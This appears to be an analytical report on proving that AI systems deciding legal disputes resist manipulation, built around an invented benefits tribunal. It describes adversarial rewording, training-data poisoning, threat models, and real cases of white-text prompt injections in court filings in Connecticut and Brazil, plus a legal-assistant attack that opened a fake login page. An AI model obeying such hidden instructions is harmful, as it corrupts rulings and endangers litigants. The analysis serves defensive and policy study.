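# Showing That AI Is Robust Enough to Manipulation and Unusual Cases to Decide Legal Disputes

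## How AI could decide legal cases, and what can mislead it

Courts, tribunals and private arbitration services have begun to use artificial intelligence to process the documents in legal disputes, mostly to summarise them or draft rulings, and in a few places to propose who should win. A system is an AI decision-maker if its output settles a case, or settles it unless a person intervenes. Like a human judge, it will get some routine cases wrong. It can also fail because someone has worded a document to produce the wrong outcome, or because an honest case is unlike anything in the data used to build it. Robustness means reaching the right outcome even when the input is unusual or changes in ways that should not matter. A court administrator, regulator, judge or litigant deciding whether to rely on such a system needs evidence of robustness, which a good accuracy score does not provide.

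The worked examples use an invented tribunal, and all its figures are illustrative. It hears 40,000 appeals a year from people whom a benefits agency has told to repay an overpayment. Each appellant submits a written statement of about 1,000 words. The tribunal can either uphold the agency's demand, in which case the appellant pays, or set it aside.

### From a case file to an outcome

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of outcomes, here "uphold" and "set aside". Engineers would train one for the tribunal on several years of past appeals, each with its statement and its result. They would first turn each statement into numbers, and the crudest way is to count words. The model multiplies each count by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score s. It converts s into p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the estimated probability that the demand should be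 set aside. The output is "set aside" if p is above one half, which happens exactly when s is above zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the probabilities fit the past results as closely as possible.

Suppose training gives "hospital" a weight of +1.2, "forgot" −0.9 and "overlooked" −0.1, with a constant of −0.5 and zero for every other word. An appellant writes that she was in hospital and forgot to report a change in her income. Her score is 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.2, so p is about 0.45 and she loses. The procedure doesn't tie these weights to any legal rule. "Hospital" has a positive weight because past appellants who used the word won more often, whatever the reason.

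Real classifiers are usually neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums, and their weights are far harder to interpret. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2021) warned in *AI for Judges*, a guide for American judges, that people cannot always follow the calculations in the inner layers. So an official who inspects the weights usually won't learn which words determined the decision in a case.

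A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead decides by predicting text. Its developers train it on a vast body of text, and it learns to give a probability for each possible continuation of whatever text it receives. To get a ruling, an operator gives it the facts, the law and the arguments, and asks for "uphold" or "set aside". The software then takes the likelier answer, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, said in a speech that Tumbridge and Peake quote that these machines "at least appear to operate on the basis that they understand English".

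Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, described an experiment of this kind that he ran with the computer scientist David Lillis. They took the facts and legal issues from real appeals in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, had language models write the best arguments for each side, and gave all of this to another language model to rule on. A language model that has to pick one of two results in this way is working as a classifier, so "classifier" covers both designs from here on. The designs differ in practice, though, because a language model needs no training on the tribunal's own past cases and its answers can be unstable. Suttle cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and the same law, often reached different conclusions.

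### Research aid, drafter, decision-maker

The same software can do very different jobs in a court. As a research aid, it finds, summarises or organises material, and a person forms a view from it. As a drafter, it writes a proposed decision, which a person can adopt, edit or reject. As a decision-maker, it decides the outcome, and a person steps in only in exceptional cases or not at all. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask whether AI augments, informs or supplants a human decision. The harm an error does depends on the role. A judge who has the file open can catch a misleading summary, but a decision-maker's error goes straight to the appellant as a demand for money.

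In practice, assisting a judge and deciding a case overlap. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times in *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) that a clerk's tentative view already influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, and that a tentative ruling from AI could do the same. A judge in the county, speaking anonymously, agreed, saying that the draft becomes the reference point even for someone who rejects it. Suttle argued in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that a model that only does "research and case analysis" still shapes what an overworked judge decides. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice* (2026) reported that Dame Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges, expects a "gradual drift" from standard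 summaries to standard outcomes.

These opinions come from experienced people, but none is supported by measurements. They still give an assessor reason to check how often the responsible person departs from a system's output, rather than rely on the system's label. Even that figure is ambiguous, because a judge who changes almost nothing may be getting excellent drafts or may have stopped checking them.

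### Where courts and arbitral bodies stand in late 2026

English courts use AI only as a research aid. In June 2026 the government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crime and had a backlog of more than 80,000 cases. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the assistants will help legal professionals and staff with research and case analysis after being tested in controlled environments. Judges get a separate tool to help identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. LBC's *AI assistants to be rolled out to Crown Courts* reported that judges as well as lawyers would use the assistants after the tests, and that the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, wanted the government to publish the results.

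A person makes the final decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* confirmed on 9 October 2026 that AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's assessment of the evidence, and it requires the responsible judge to verify and approve any AI material. In one modest use already under way, the judge writes a judgment in the normal way and software then suggests how to anonymise it, as Birss explained in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

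Since February 2026, about six civil judges in Los Angeles County have had access to Learned Hand, a commercial tool that summarises motions and writes tentative rulings. The judge must review and edit a draft before adopting it, so here too a person decides. But court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges need not disclose whether they used the tool, so a losing party cannot be sure whether there was an AI draft to question.

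The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of dispute resolution, gives AI more of the work. Its AI Arbitrator opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who argue on documents alone, and AAA-ICDR, the association together with its international arm, says it trained the system on its own past awards. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,500 and sets out the sequence:

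- The parties upload their claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the system summarises the case.
- The parties check the summary and comment on it. A human arbitrator reads the comments and confirms the structure for the legal analysis.
- The system writes the analysis and drafts an award.
- The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and finalises it.

Commercial disputes now qualify as well, and both sides must opt in, according to the service's own page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. The award has no force until the human arbitrator signs and issues it, the association stressed in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*. A person therefore formally makes the final decision, but it is harder to tell how much of the deciding that person does. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the whole concept is to "let the AI lead", with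 the human there to review and validate. The parties never see the draft award, so they cannot compare it with the one they receive. The system's record in real disputes also cannot be long, because it had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's bulletin *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Among these services, aiADR comes closest to an AI decision-maker. ADR Chambers (2026), a Toronto arbitration company, launched it in August 2026 for disputes over small sums. The company says the software makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound before the award is issued. Some services may have no human approval at all. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, wrote in February that people in arbitration were finding ways to use AI to "even entirely decide cases".

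### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has built or altered so that the model gives an outcome that the law and facts do not support. Suppose the law is against the appellant with the score of −0.2, so "uphold" is the right result. Her adviser has noticed that people who say they "overlooked" a change in their income do better than people who say they "forgot" it, and changes her wording to match. The score becomes 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, p rises to about 0.65, and the model overturns the demand, even though no fact has changed and no human reader would see a legal difference.

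Other attacks on a language model include instructions hidden in court filings, such as the "white text" that UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) lists among the subjects of the English guidance. Ordinary good advocacy is not an attack, because a lawyer who rewrites a muddled statement to make a sound defence clear is helping the tribunal reach the right outcome.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the model was trained and tested on, whether or not anyone meant to mislead it. Suppose Parliament creates a new benefit in April and the first appeals about it arrive in June. Every training case predates the new rules, but the classifier will still output "uphold" or "set aside" because those are its only options. In the toy model, a statement with none of the words the model gives weight to gets a score equal to the constant, −0.5, which gives a p of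 about 0.38. The appellant loses by default, and the result looks like any other moderately confident one.

### Why high accuracy gives little assurance about either

If f(x) is the outcome that the system gives in case x, and y is the right outcome, then accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y when x is drawn from the ordinary mix of cases. Robustness at a particular case is stricter, because it requires that f(x′) = y for every version x′ that differs from x only in ways that should not matter. If each word in a 1,000-word statement had one harmless substitute, the appellant could write the statement in 2^1000 ways, a number with 302 digits, and an accuracy test would try only one of them.

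Suppose the tribunal tests its system on 2,000 past appeals and the system gets 1,940 right, or 97%. If future appeals resemble past ones, that implies about 1,200 wrong outcomes a year out of 40,000. Some types of appeal may occur only once in a thousand cases, or 40 times a year. The test set would contain about two appeals of any one such type on average, and there is a 13 or 14% chance that it would contain none. The system could get every appeal of that type wrong and its overall accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

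Deliberate manipulation makes the test even less reliable, because the manipulator controls how often the odd case appears. A wording that nobody used in the past cannot affect the score on past cases. Suppose it then spreads, and 2,000 appellants a year use it to win appeals that should fail. Wrong outcomes would rise from 1,200 to about 3,100, while the score on the old test would stay at 97%.

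That arithmetic is hypothetical, but Suttle and Lillis have evidence that accuracy studies can overlook a real weakness. Suttle contrasts their work with a study by Posner and Saran, who concluded that the language model GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and was less swayed by sympathy for a defendant than real judges are. He and Lillis measured persuadability, or how much the outcome depends on which advocate argued each side. They used four language models of varying quality as advocates, assigned them to the two sides at random, and ran 24,000 trials across 20 judge models or set-ups. Because sides were assigned at random, a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would side with the stronger advocate about half the time. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending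 on the judge model.

All the cases were appeals that had split the human judges, so either answer was arguable, and a ruling that follows the better argument is not obviously wrong. The models' rulings might shift much less in clear cases. Suttle also points out that nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, so the figures don't show whether the models are easier to persuade than the people they would assist or replace.

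## The argument for proving robustness before use

The argument for demanding evidence of robustness before a court relies on an AI decision-maker has six steps. Two are normative, two are empirical, and the other two follow from those four.

1. A legal decision is legitimate only if it turns on features of the case that the law makes relevant (normative).
2. Parties have a motive to shape what the system reads, and they have the means (empirical).
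3. A trained model can change its outcome when an irrelevant feature changes, and its average accuracy may not reveal this (empirical).
4. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that the system's decisions will be legitimate.
5. A court may not impose decisions on people until it has good reason to think that those decisions will be legitimate (normative).
6. Someone must therefore show that the system is robust before the court uses it.

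Step 5 is easy to overlook. Without it, a court that didn't know whether a system was robust could start using it and see what happened. The step is weaker in arbitration, where both sides have agreed to the system, although their agreement means little if nobody told them how easily one side could manipulate the system.

*The Risks of Machine Learning Models in Judicial Decision-Making* (Koneracká, 2025) comes close to this argument. Koneracká, a constitutional lawyer in Bratislava, contends that adversarial attacks threaten the independence of the courts because they let someone else steer the result. She infers from the technical literature, without an experiment of her own, that overfitting makes these attacks easier. Overfitting happens when a model learns its training cases so closely, including irrelevant details, that small differences in a new case cause errors. Her conclusion differs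 from step 6. She would limit courts to analytical tools, and would allow systems that predict or justify outcomes only under rules that govern their training and the people who train them.

Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023), in *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, draw on AI safety research to ask how to align an artificial judge with a court's goals and values in general. They draw attention to specification and assurance. Specification means stating what the system should do, including when values conflict. Assurance means being able to check and control what it does. Ross, Egler and Bastian (2023), in *Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial*, list the four assurance mechanisms in Winter, Hollman and Manheim's paper: verifiability, transparency, interpretability and interruptibility (the capacity to stop or alter unwanted behaviour). Winter and his co-authors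 suggest adopting such mechanisms as courts' use of AI progresses, which is a looser timetable than requiring them before use.

Nobody can test whether an outcome is robust to irrelevant changes until somebody has specified which changes are irrelevant. In the invented tribunal, "forgot" and "overlooked" look interchangeable, but a lawyer might argue that "overlooked" implies the appellant had the letter in front of her.

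### How well the premises hold up

Most people would agree that a decision should depend on relevant features, but it is less clear what that requires. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a standard puzzle in which a bus causes a crash and the only evidence is that one company runs 80% of the city's buses. A rule of always blaming that company would be right about four times in five. Vandenburgh holds that this is not enough to punish the company, because the figure has no direct connection with who caused this crash. He thinks an accurate model can have the same defect, so he requires instead that the model's answer could not easily have been wrong.

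That is a demand about outcomes, so a model has some freedom in how it reaches them. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report x but also receives an irrelevant input y, where each is either 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0. If x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3 depending on y. So y can affect z but never the answer. If an outcome "turns on" a feature only when changing the feature can change the outcome, an assessor can check step 1 by changing irrelevant features and watching the outcome, without understanding the model's inner layers.

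The motive in step 2 is clear, since the appellant has to pay if she loses. The Justice Gap reported Dame Victoria Sharp's warning that ordinary litigants may now be able to fabricate evidence, which once took specialist skill. Rewording a statement takes less skill than fabricating evidence. Koneracká adds that the people who train a model know its weak spots, and she regards these people as the greatest risk. She sees a contradiction in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight when courts use AI but focuses too little on the humans who train it. None of this evidence measures how many litigants would try to mislead a system. The number could be small at first in a tribunal where most people write their own statements.

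Step 3 has direct evidence, though the part from legal systems is old. Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, attacked early systems that predict a case's outcome from a description of its facts, and found that none of them could handle the attacks. Those systems predate today's language models. More recently, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined language models that grade other models' answers as harmful or harmless. The paper calls these graders "judges". They have nothing to do with courts, but they do the similar job of reading a text and choosing between outcomes. Graders with high validation scores became much less reliable when attacks distorted the answers or when the answers came from an unfamiliar model, and many did little better than guessing. Changing the cut-off between harmful and harmless would not have fixed this, because the graders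 also scored badly on a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off.

These results are enough to establish step 3, which is only that a model can fail in this way. They don't show that any particular court's system does. Some supposed examples may also not be failures. Koneracká illustrates attacks with a sentence from a constitutional ruling that the complainant's right "was violated". One of her alterations swaps the letter o for a zero in the word for "was", which no human reader would treat as a change of meaning. Another inserts "probably" before "was violated". A model that reacted to that might be reading correctly, because a probable violation is a weaker finding.

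Even if a system is highly accurate across a broad range of cases, the person whose case it decides has no guarantee that it is accurate in theirs. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) makes this point about software that produces evidence against criminal defendants. It proposes letting the defence choose the inputs on which to test the software, so that the test covers cases like the defendant's. An appellant could reasonably ask for the same when software makes the ruling itself.

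### No such input, or a tolerable risk?

"Robust" in step 6 could mean two things. The absolute reading is that no input a party could file would produce the wrong outcome. The tolerable-risk reading is that such inputs may exist, but the wrongful outcomes they cause in practice must stay below a limit the court has set in advance.

In the notation of the previous section, the absolute reading requires f(x′) = y for every case and every version x′ that a party could file. The tolerable-risk reading requires that the probability of f(x′) ≠ y is at most some limit t when x′ is drawn from what parties actually file. Accuracy on past cases does not measure this probability, because the parties in those cases were not trying to mislead a model.

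Evidence about what is likely can never establish the absolute reading. As *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, a probability distribution makes some inputs more likely than others but doesn't stop anyone from submitting an unlikely one. The paper mentions shrinking the problem by assuming that the system doesn't accept certain inputs at all. If the invented tribunal replaced the free-form statement with 20 yes-or-no questions, the form could be filled in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A computer could run the model on every one, but somebody would still have to decide the right outcome for each. The tribunal would also miss anything an appellant needed to explain that the questions didn't cover.

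Vandenburgh rejects the absolute reading as a general condition for trusting a model. People fail it too, since a convincing enough lie can fool anyone, yet we still learn from what others tell us. He thinks trust depends instead on whether the system works in a setting where an attack is likely enough. He accepts that stricter robustness may be necessary where operators can't secure the inputs and adversaries are likely to be sophisticated, such as on social media.

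A court is more like social media than like his main example, a hospital that diagnoses Covid from chest X-rays. The hospital can restrict access to its image files, but a tribunal has to read what the appellant sends because she has a right to be heard, and she wants a particular answer. How sophisticated she is likely to be depends on the court. Someone disputing a few hundred pounds probably won't hire an expert to probe the model, but a company in a large commercial arbitration might.

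Vandenburgh's argument also gives honest parties a reason to care. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a driver in an area full of fake barns happens to look at one of the few real ones. The driver correctly believes it is a barn but doesn't know it is, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Suppose the invented tribunal properly sets aside 10,000 demands a year and another 2,000 appellants win with a trick, so that one in six wins is undeserved. An honest appellant who won has the right result, but the agency has a reason to doubt it.

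The six steps support the tolerable-risk reading but not the absolute one. They show that attacks are likely and that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure a model's resistance to them, which is a reason to test that resistance. They don't show that one remaining fault makes every decision illegitimate, a standard that human courts would also fail. On the tolerable-risk reading, safeguards outside the model also help determine whether the risk is tolerable, since they can stop a manipulated filing from leading to a wrong decision.

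### Whether AI only has to beat human judges

Winter (2022) argues in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that AI doesn't have to be perfect to play an important role in the judiciary, only better than human intelligence. He even suggests that courts may be obliged to adopt AI that meets this standard. He is writing about discrimination, but the principle clearly applies to robustness too. If human judges make more mistakes than the AI, then waiting for proof of its robustness means accepting those extra mistakes in the meantime.

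His main evidence is a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. They used an older kind of AI, a set of decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of simple questions. They trained it on data about 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including each defendant's criminal record, current charge and other factors available to the judge. On more than 100,000 separate cases, the algorithm was better than the judges at predicting which defendants would fail to appear in court or be re-arrested after release. In simulations, it could have reduced crime by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing crime. Winter adds that it could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time.

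These are large gains, but they have little bearing on manipulation. Defendants don't write their own criminal records, and no one arrested in 2010 had reason to tailor his file to an algorithm that didn't yet exist. Bail decisions also have an unusually clear measure of success, which is whether a released defendant appears in court. When a tribunal rules that a benefits claimant must repay, no comparable later event shows whether the ruling was right. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, argues that such comparisons are hard to make in any area of law, including bail.

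Hasday gives the robot umpire in minor-league baseball as an example of a machine that everyone accepts as more accurate than people. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and the machine tracks the pitch by radar. Unlike a pitcher, who can change the radar reading only by throwing the ball somewhere else, an appellant can change a classifier's input without changing any fact about her case.

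Posner and Saran's 2025 experiment is more relevant. It found that sympathy swayed GPT-4o less than it sways real judges. Sympathy is often legally irrelevant, so this is evidence of robustness to one irrelevant feature. But an opponent looking for weaknesses would try more than sympathy, and the persuadability that Suttle and Lillis measured is an obvious one to test next.

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would evaluate an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, regardless of how it produced them. He proposes a blind competition in which the program and, say, ten average performers carry out ten tasks, and a panel of experts assesses the results. He would accept the program if it does at least as well as the average performer. For judges, the panel would decide whose opinions are most persuasive. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, objects to this approach, arguing that a system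 can sound like a judge and state the law as a judge would without doing what a judge does.

Even someone who disagrees with Paar should see a gap in the test. The panel reads the opinion the program wrote on the papers it received, but never sees what it would have written if one side had worded its papers differently. A program could write ten excellent opinions and still write an equally excellent one for the other side after an irrelevant change to the filing. Volokh accepts an AI judge only if its operators can adequately protect it against hacking and similar attacks, so he does not oppose the argument on this point.

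Manipulation can cancel out the benefit of an AI that makes fewer errors on average. Suppose human judges in the invented tribunal decide 5% of appeals wrongly, or 2,000 a year, while the AI decides 1,200 wrongly. Switching to the AI then avoids 800 wrong outcomes a year. But suppose someone finds a trick that wouldn't work on a human judge but makes the AI grant any appeal that ought to fail. About 3% of the people who use it would have won wrongly anyway, so every 100 users add about 97 wrong outcomes. The gain disappears once about 825 people a year, or roughly 2% of appellants, use the trick.

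Winter's principle still holds. If AI still outperforms human judges when people try to manipulate both, that is a good reason to use it, and human performance seems a sensible starting point for the limit t. But the comparison has to use the filings people will send once they know a model is deciding. Hasday's own proposal is to score an AI judge by how well it matches human judges' decisions on appeals from lower judges. That test would have the same problem if it used only appeals from before the system was introduced.

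### Human judges can be manipulated too

People have bribed and threatened judges, and Volokh cites an account of Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s in which half the judges in the country's largest circuit court system could be bought or made to comply. Lawyers also play on judges' prejudices, and clients hire advocates whom the judge likes. A program has no salary or family that someone could use to pressure it. Koneracká's warning about insiders qualifies this advantage, because a briber could approach the engineers instead. Volokh also raises the possibility that a designer could build in a hidden way to control the program and sell access to it.

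Volokh nevertheless thinks the danger may be greater with AI, because one program decides far more cases than one judge, so an attacker gains more by defeating it. Suppose the invented tribunal has 100 human judges who each hear 400 appeals a year, and each judge independently has a 1% chance of having a serious exploitable weakness. On average, 400 appeals a year are exposed, and the chance that five or more judges have such a weakness is below half of one percent. If one model with the same 1% chance replaces them all, the average is still 400, but there is a 1% chance that all 40,000 appeals are exposed. A court that wants to avoid a system-wide failure can reasonably demand stronger evidence of robustness for the model than for any one judge. Real judges aren't fully independent, as he acknowledges, because they share backgrounds and biases, so the real difference is smaller.

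Using several different models would help only if they had different weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers discouraging evidence, since averaging the verdicts of several graders did not fix the failures.

Litigants' ability to rehearse may matter even more than scale. Volokh points out that if anyone can run the program, a litigant could try thousands of versions of the same case to find one that wins for no good reason. Rich litigants already test their strategies on mock juries, but a mock jury isn't an exact copy of the real one. Suppose one harmless rewording in a thousand flips a particular outcome, independently of the others. A litigant who submits one untested version has a 0.1% chance of benefiting. A litigant who can try 1,000 versions on a copy of the program has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and with 5,000 versions the chance is over 99%. A fault that would hardly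 affect the results of an accuracy test would therefore almost certainly help anyone who can run enough versions. Keeping the program secret would make this harder, but Volokh notes that it would also stop advocacy groups from checking the program for bias themselves.

However, a shared model can be easier to correct than human judges. An engineer can fix a fault in the model once and every later appeal benefits, whereas a tribunal whose 100 judges share a bad habit has to retrain them all and hope that it works. The tribunal can also run the year's earlier statements through the corrected model and list the outcomes that change, which gives it a place to start looking for people it has wronged.

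But the repair comes only after somebody notices the fault, and a successful trick looks like an ordinary win. If 2,000 people a year use a trick and the tribunal takes six months to discover it, about 1,000 appeals will already have been affected. The engineer may also block one wording but miss a close variant that works just as well. So the value of a shared repair depends on how quickly the tribunal can detect a trick and whether it has the power to reopen the affected decisions.

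## What would have to be ruled out in a court

Nobody can check a limit on manipulated outcomes without first saying who might manipulate the system. Security engineers do this in a threat model, which also states what those people know, what they can change and what they want. A threat model for the invented tribunal could look like this.

| Actor | Access | Means | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
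| Appellant | Her own statement | Hidden text copied from a website; rewording; leaving out awkward facts | Avoid repaying |
| Adviser or lawyer with many clients | Every statement the office files, with the results; perhaps a copy of the model | Trying thousands of wordings; reusing a template that works | Win more appeals |
| Benefits agency | The papers and results of all 40,000 appeals | Standard phrases that favour "uphold"; selective records | Keep its demands in force |
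| Vendor | The model, its training data and every update | Poisoned training data; tuning the model to the tribunal's acceptance test | Keep the contract, or sell influence |
| Insider at the tribunal | Past cases used for training, the model's instructions, live files | Poisoned training data; altered instructions; leaking a copy | A bribe, a favour or a grudge |

An appellant who files one statement gets one attempt. An adviser who files 500 a year can learn from the results, and the agency can learn far more because it is a party to every appeal. It could use the 40,000 statements and outcomes it sees each year to train an imitation of the tribunal's classifier, then search that imitation for wordings that help its case, even if the tribunal never released the real classifier.

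Poisoned training data means past cases that somebody has planted or mislabelled to give the trained model a weakness. In the toy model, "overlooked" has a weight of −0.1. An insider who relabelled enough lost appeals containing that word as wins would push the weight above zero, and could then tell a friendly adviser to use the word. The two court incidents described below involved a litigant and two lawyers, so the worry about vendors and insiders is based on arguments such as Koneracká's and Volokh's.

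When a party leaves out facts, a wrong decision does not always show a flaw in the model. If an appellant never mentions a letter that warned her about the overpayment, her statement would mislead a human judge too. The tribunal can remedy this by asking the agency for its records or by questioning her. The model has failed only if the letter was in the file and did not affect its decision, or if a judge would have noticed the gap and asked about it.

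### Instructions that only software reads

Prompt injection is text placed in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. Software that prepares a filing for a language model often extracts the words and discards the layout, so white letters on a white page are extracted like any others. The model then receives the operator's request for a ruling and the words of the filing as one run of text, and may not distinguish between them. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes a 2025 warning about this from Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana. Besides white text, Brazil's National Council of Justice, CNJ (2026), lists the body of a petition, attachments, file metadata and comments as hiding places.

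Hidden text can also change the output of a simple word-counting classifier, even though it doesn't follow instructions. The appellant who was in hospital and forgot to report her income had a score of −0.2. If she adds the word "hospital" once more in white text, the model counts it twice and the score becomes 2.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.0. Her estimated probability of winning rises from 0.45 to 0.73.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

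In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over access to health care records. A clerk refused his request for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has missed a required step. On 24 July 2026 he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". According to the court's decision, as Techdirt quotes it, the motion contained tiny white text under its heading and at the end. The text was an instruction to any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing and to work towards undoing the clerk's refusal.

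Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working for the court noticed extra white space. A commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on the legal news site Mondaq says Judge Walter Spader Jr. caught the passage on a printout. Either way, someone at the court found it by noticing that a page looked odd, and an instruction in the file's metadata would not have left a gap on the page.

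Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. Elliott's next filing contained a hidden line of nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with the hidden message "hi :) i hope yo ucant see me" and the other with a hidden link to a video. He told the court that the original text was an audit of its AI systems. He doubted that anyone was reading his pleadings, because some of the court's orders had contained only the word "DENIED". He said the later messages were jokes.

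Elliott defended the audit to 404 Media by arguing that it had only two possible outcomes. If the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the text, and if the court did use AI, the text would confirm that an AI system had processed the document. But a model that obeyed the instruction would also have supported his motion. He could have tested whether software was reading his filings by asking it to include a harmless word in its output.

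Spader did not believe him. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader had already denied the motion after reading it on paper, according to a separate case note on Mondaq. He sanctioned Elliott anyway. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote, as quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), because the instruction could have misled an AI tool used by any reader, including the other side's lawyers. He compared the instruction to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the opposing party cannot see or answer.

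No rule explicitly covered this conduct. Connecticut had adopted a rule in June 2026 requiring people to verify what AI tools produce for their filings, but Spader observed that it addressed unreliable output, not manipulated input. He relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, explain that he also found the conduct incompatible with the certification of good faith that the court's rules require. They describe the ruling as apparently the first in the United States to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court.

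Elliott can continue his case and still use AI to prepare documents, but he must file them on paper. That should defeat white text, which doesn't survive printing and scanning, but Elliott told 404 Media that light grey text might survive.

The attack's hidden text reached no model because of how the court used AI, and that can change. Spader himself used Google's Gemini to translate a foreign ruling, and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. If court staff began summarising filings with similar tools, the same text would reach a model.

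404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against it. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but it was a single trial, and a weak motion might have lost anyway. To isolate the effect of the hidden text, the reporters would have needed to run the motion many times with and without it. ChatGPT's explanation adds little evidence because the reporters' question had already suggested the answer. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models caught hidden instructions and others missed them.

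### The labour court in Parauapebas

The foreign ruling that Spader translated came from Brazil, where a court did use an AI system to read the file. The case was an ordinary worker's claim in the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, worth R$842,500.87 according to OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar. In May 2026 the court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction in white type. According to Jones Walker on Mondaq, the text instructed the tribunal's AI to treat the filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents.

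The system was Galileu, which Marques describes in *Prompt injection* as a generative tool that helps judges and staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. A regional labour court developed it, and the national council for the labour courts then deployed it more widely. Galileu flagged the passage and blocked it before the language model processed it. The court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about R$84,000 or US$16,000, and referred them to the bar.

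This incident is better evidence than the Connecticut case that a court can catch such an attack, because here there was a model to attack. But the screening caught the hidden instruction so early that the incident doesn't show whether the model would have followed it. OAB-MT also points out that white text on a white background is the simplest way to hide an instruction.

According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the defendant never responded to the claim or came to the hearing. Challenging documents is normally the other side's job, but no opponent was there to do that or to notice the hidden instruction, so the court had only its own checks. If the defendant had hired a lawyer, the instruction might have worked on that lawyer's AI tools as well.

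Brazilian institutions treat these attempts as misconduct rather than carelessness. In *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026), the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG) classifies them as a new form of bad-faith litigation. This distinguishes them from the more familiar problem of lawyers who file invented citations because they failed to check an AI tool's work.

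An attacker may also want something other than a favourable ruling. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor hid text in a document, disguised it as a witness quotation, and gave the document to Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers. When they asked Vincent for the document's quotations, its output made a fake login page appear over the chat window. Anyone who typed a password there would have sent it to the attacker. The vendor, vLex, fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it. In a commentary on Mondaq, Jones Walker concludes that the danger depends on both what a tool reads and what it can do with its output. The invented tribunal could therefore add a row to its table for outsiders whose documents a party files innocently.

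### How many people would try it

Two sanctions are poor evidence of how common these attempts are, because courts can punish only the ones they find. In recruitment, about 1% of 196,682 résumés reportedly contained hidden prompts. At that rate, the invented tribunal would receive about 400 statements with hidden prompts a year.

Courts could see fewer or more hidden prompts than employers do. A job applicant risks little beyond the job and can send the same file to dozens of employers, while a lawyer risks a fine and a professional complaint. But an appellant who faces a large demand may be desperate, and could copy the trick from a website without understanding that it is misconduct. A count of hidden prompts also misses anyone who only rewords a document, because rewording leaves no hidden text to detect.

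So 1% is a reasonable figure to try in a calculation but a poor forecast. The tribunal could work out the harm at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or 40, 400 and 2,000 attempts a year. To do this, it would also need the share of attempts that succeed, which only testing can supply.

### Argument is supposed to change the outcome

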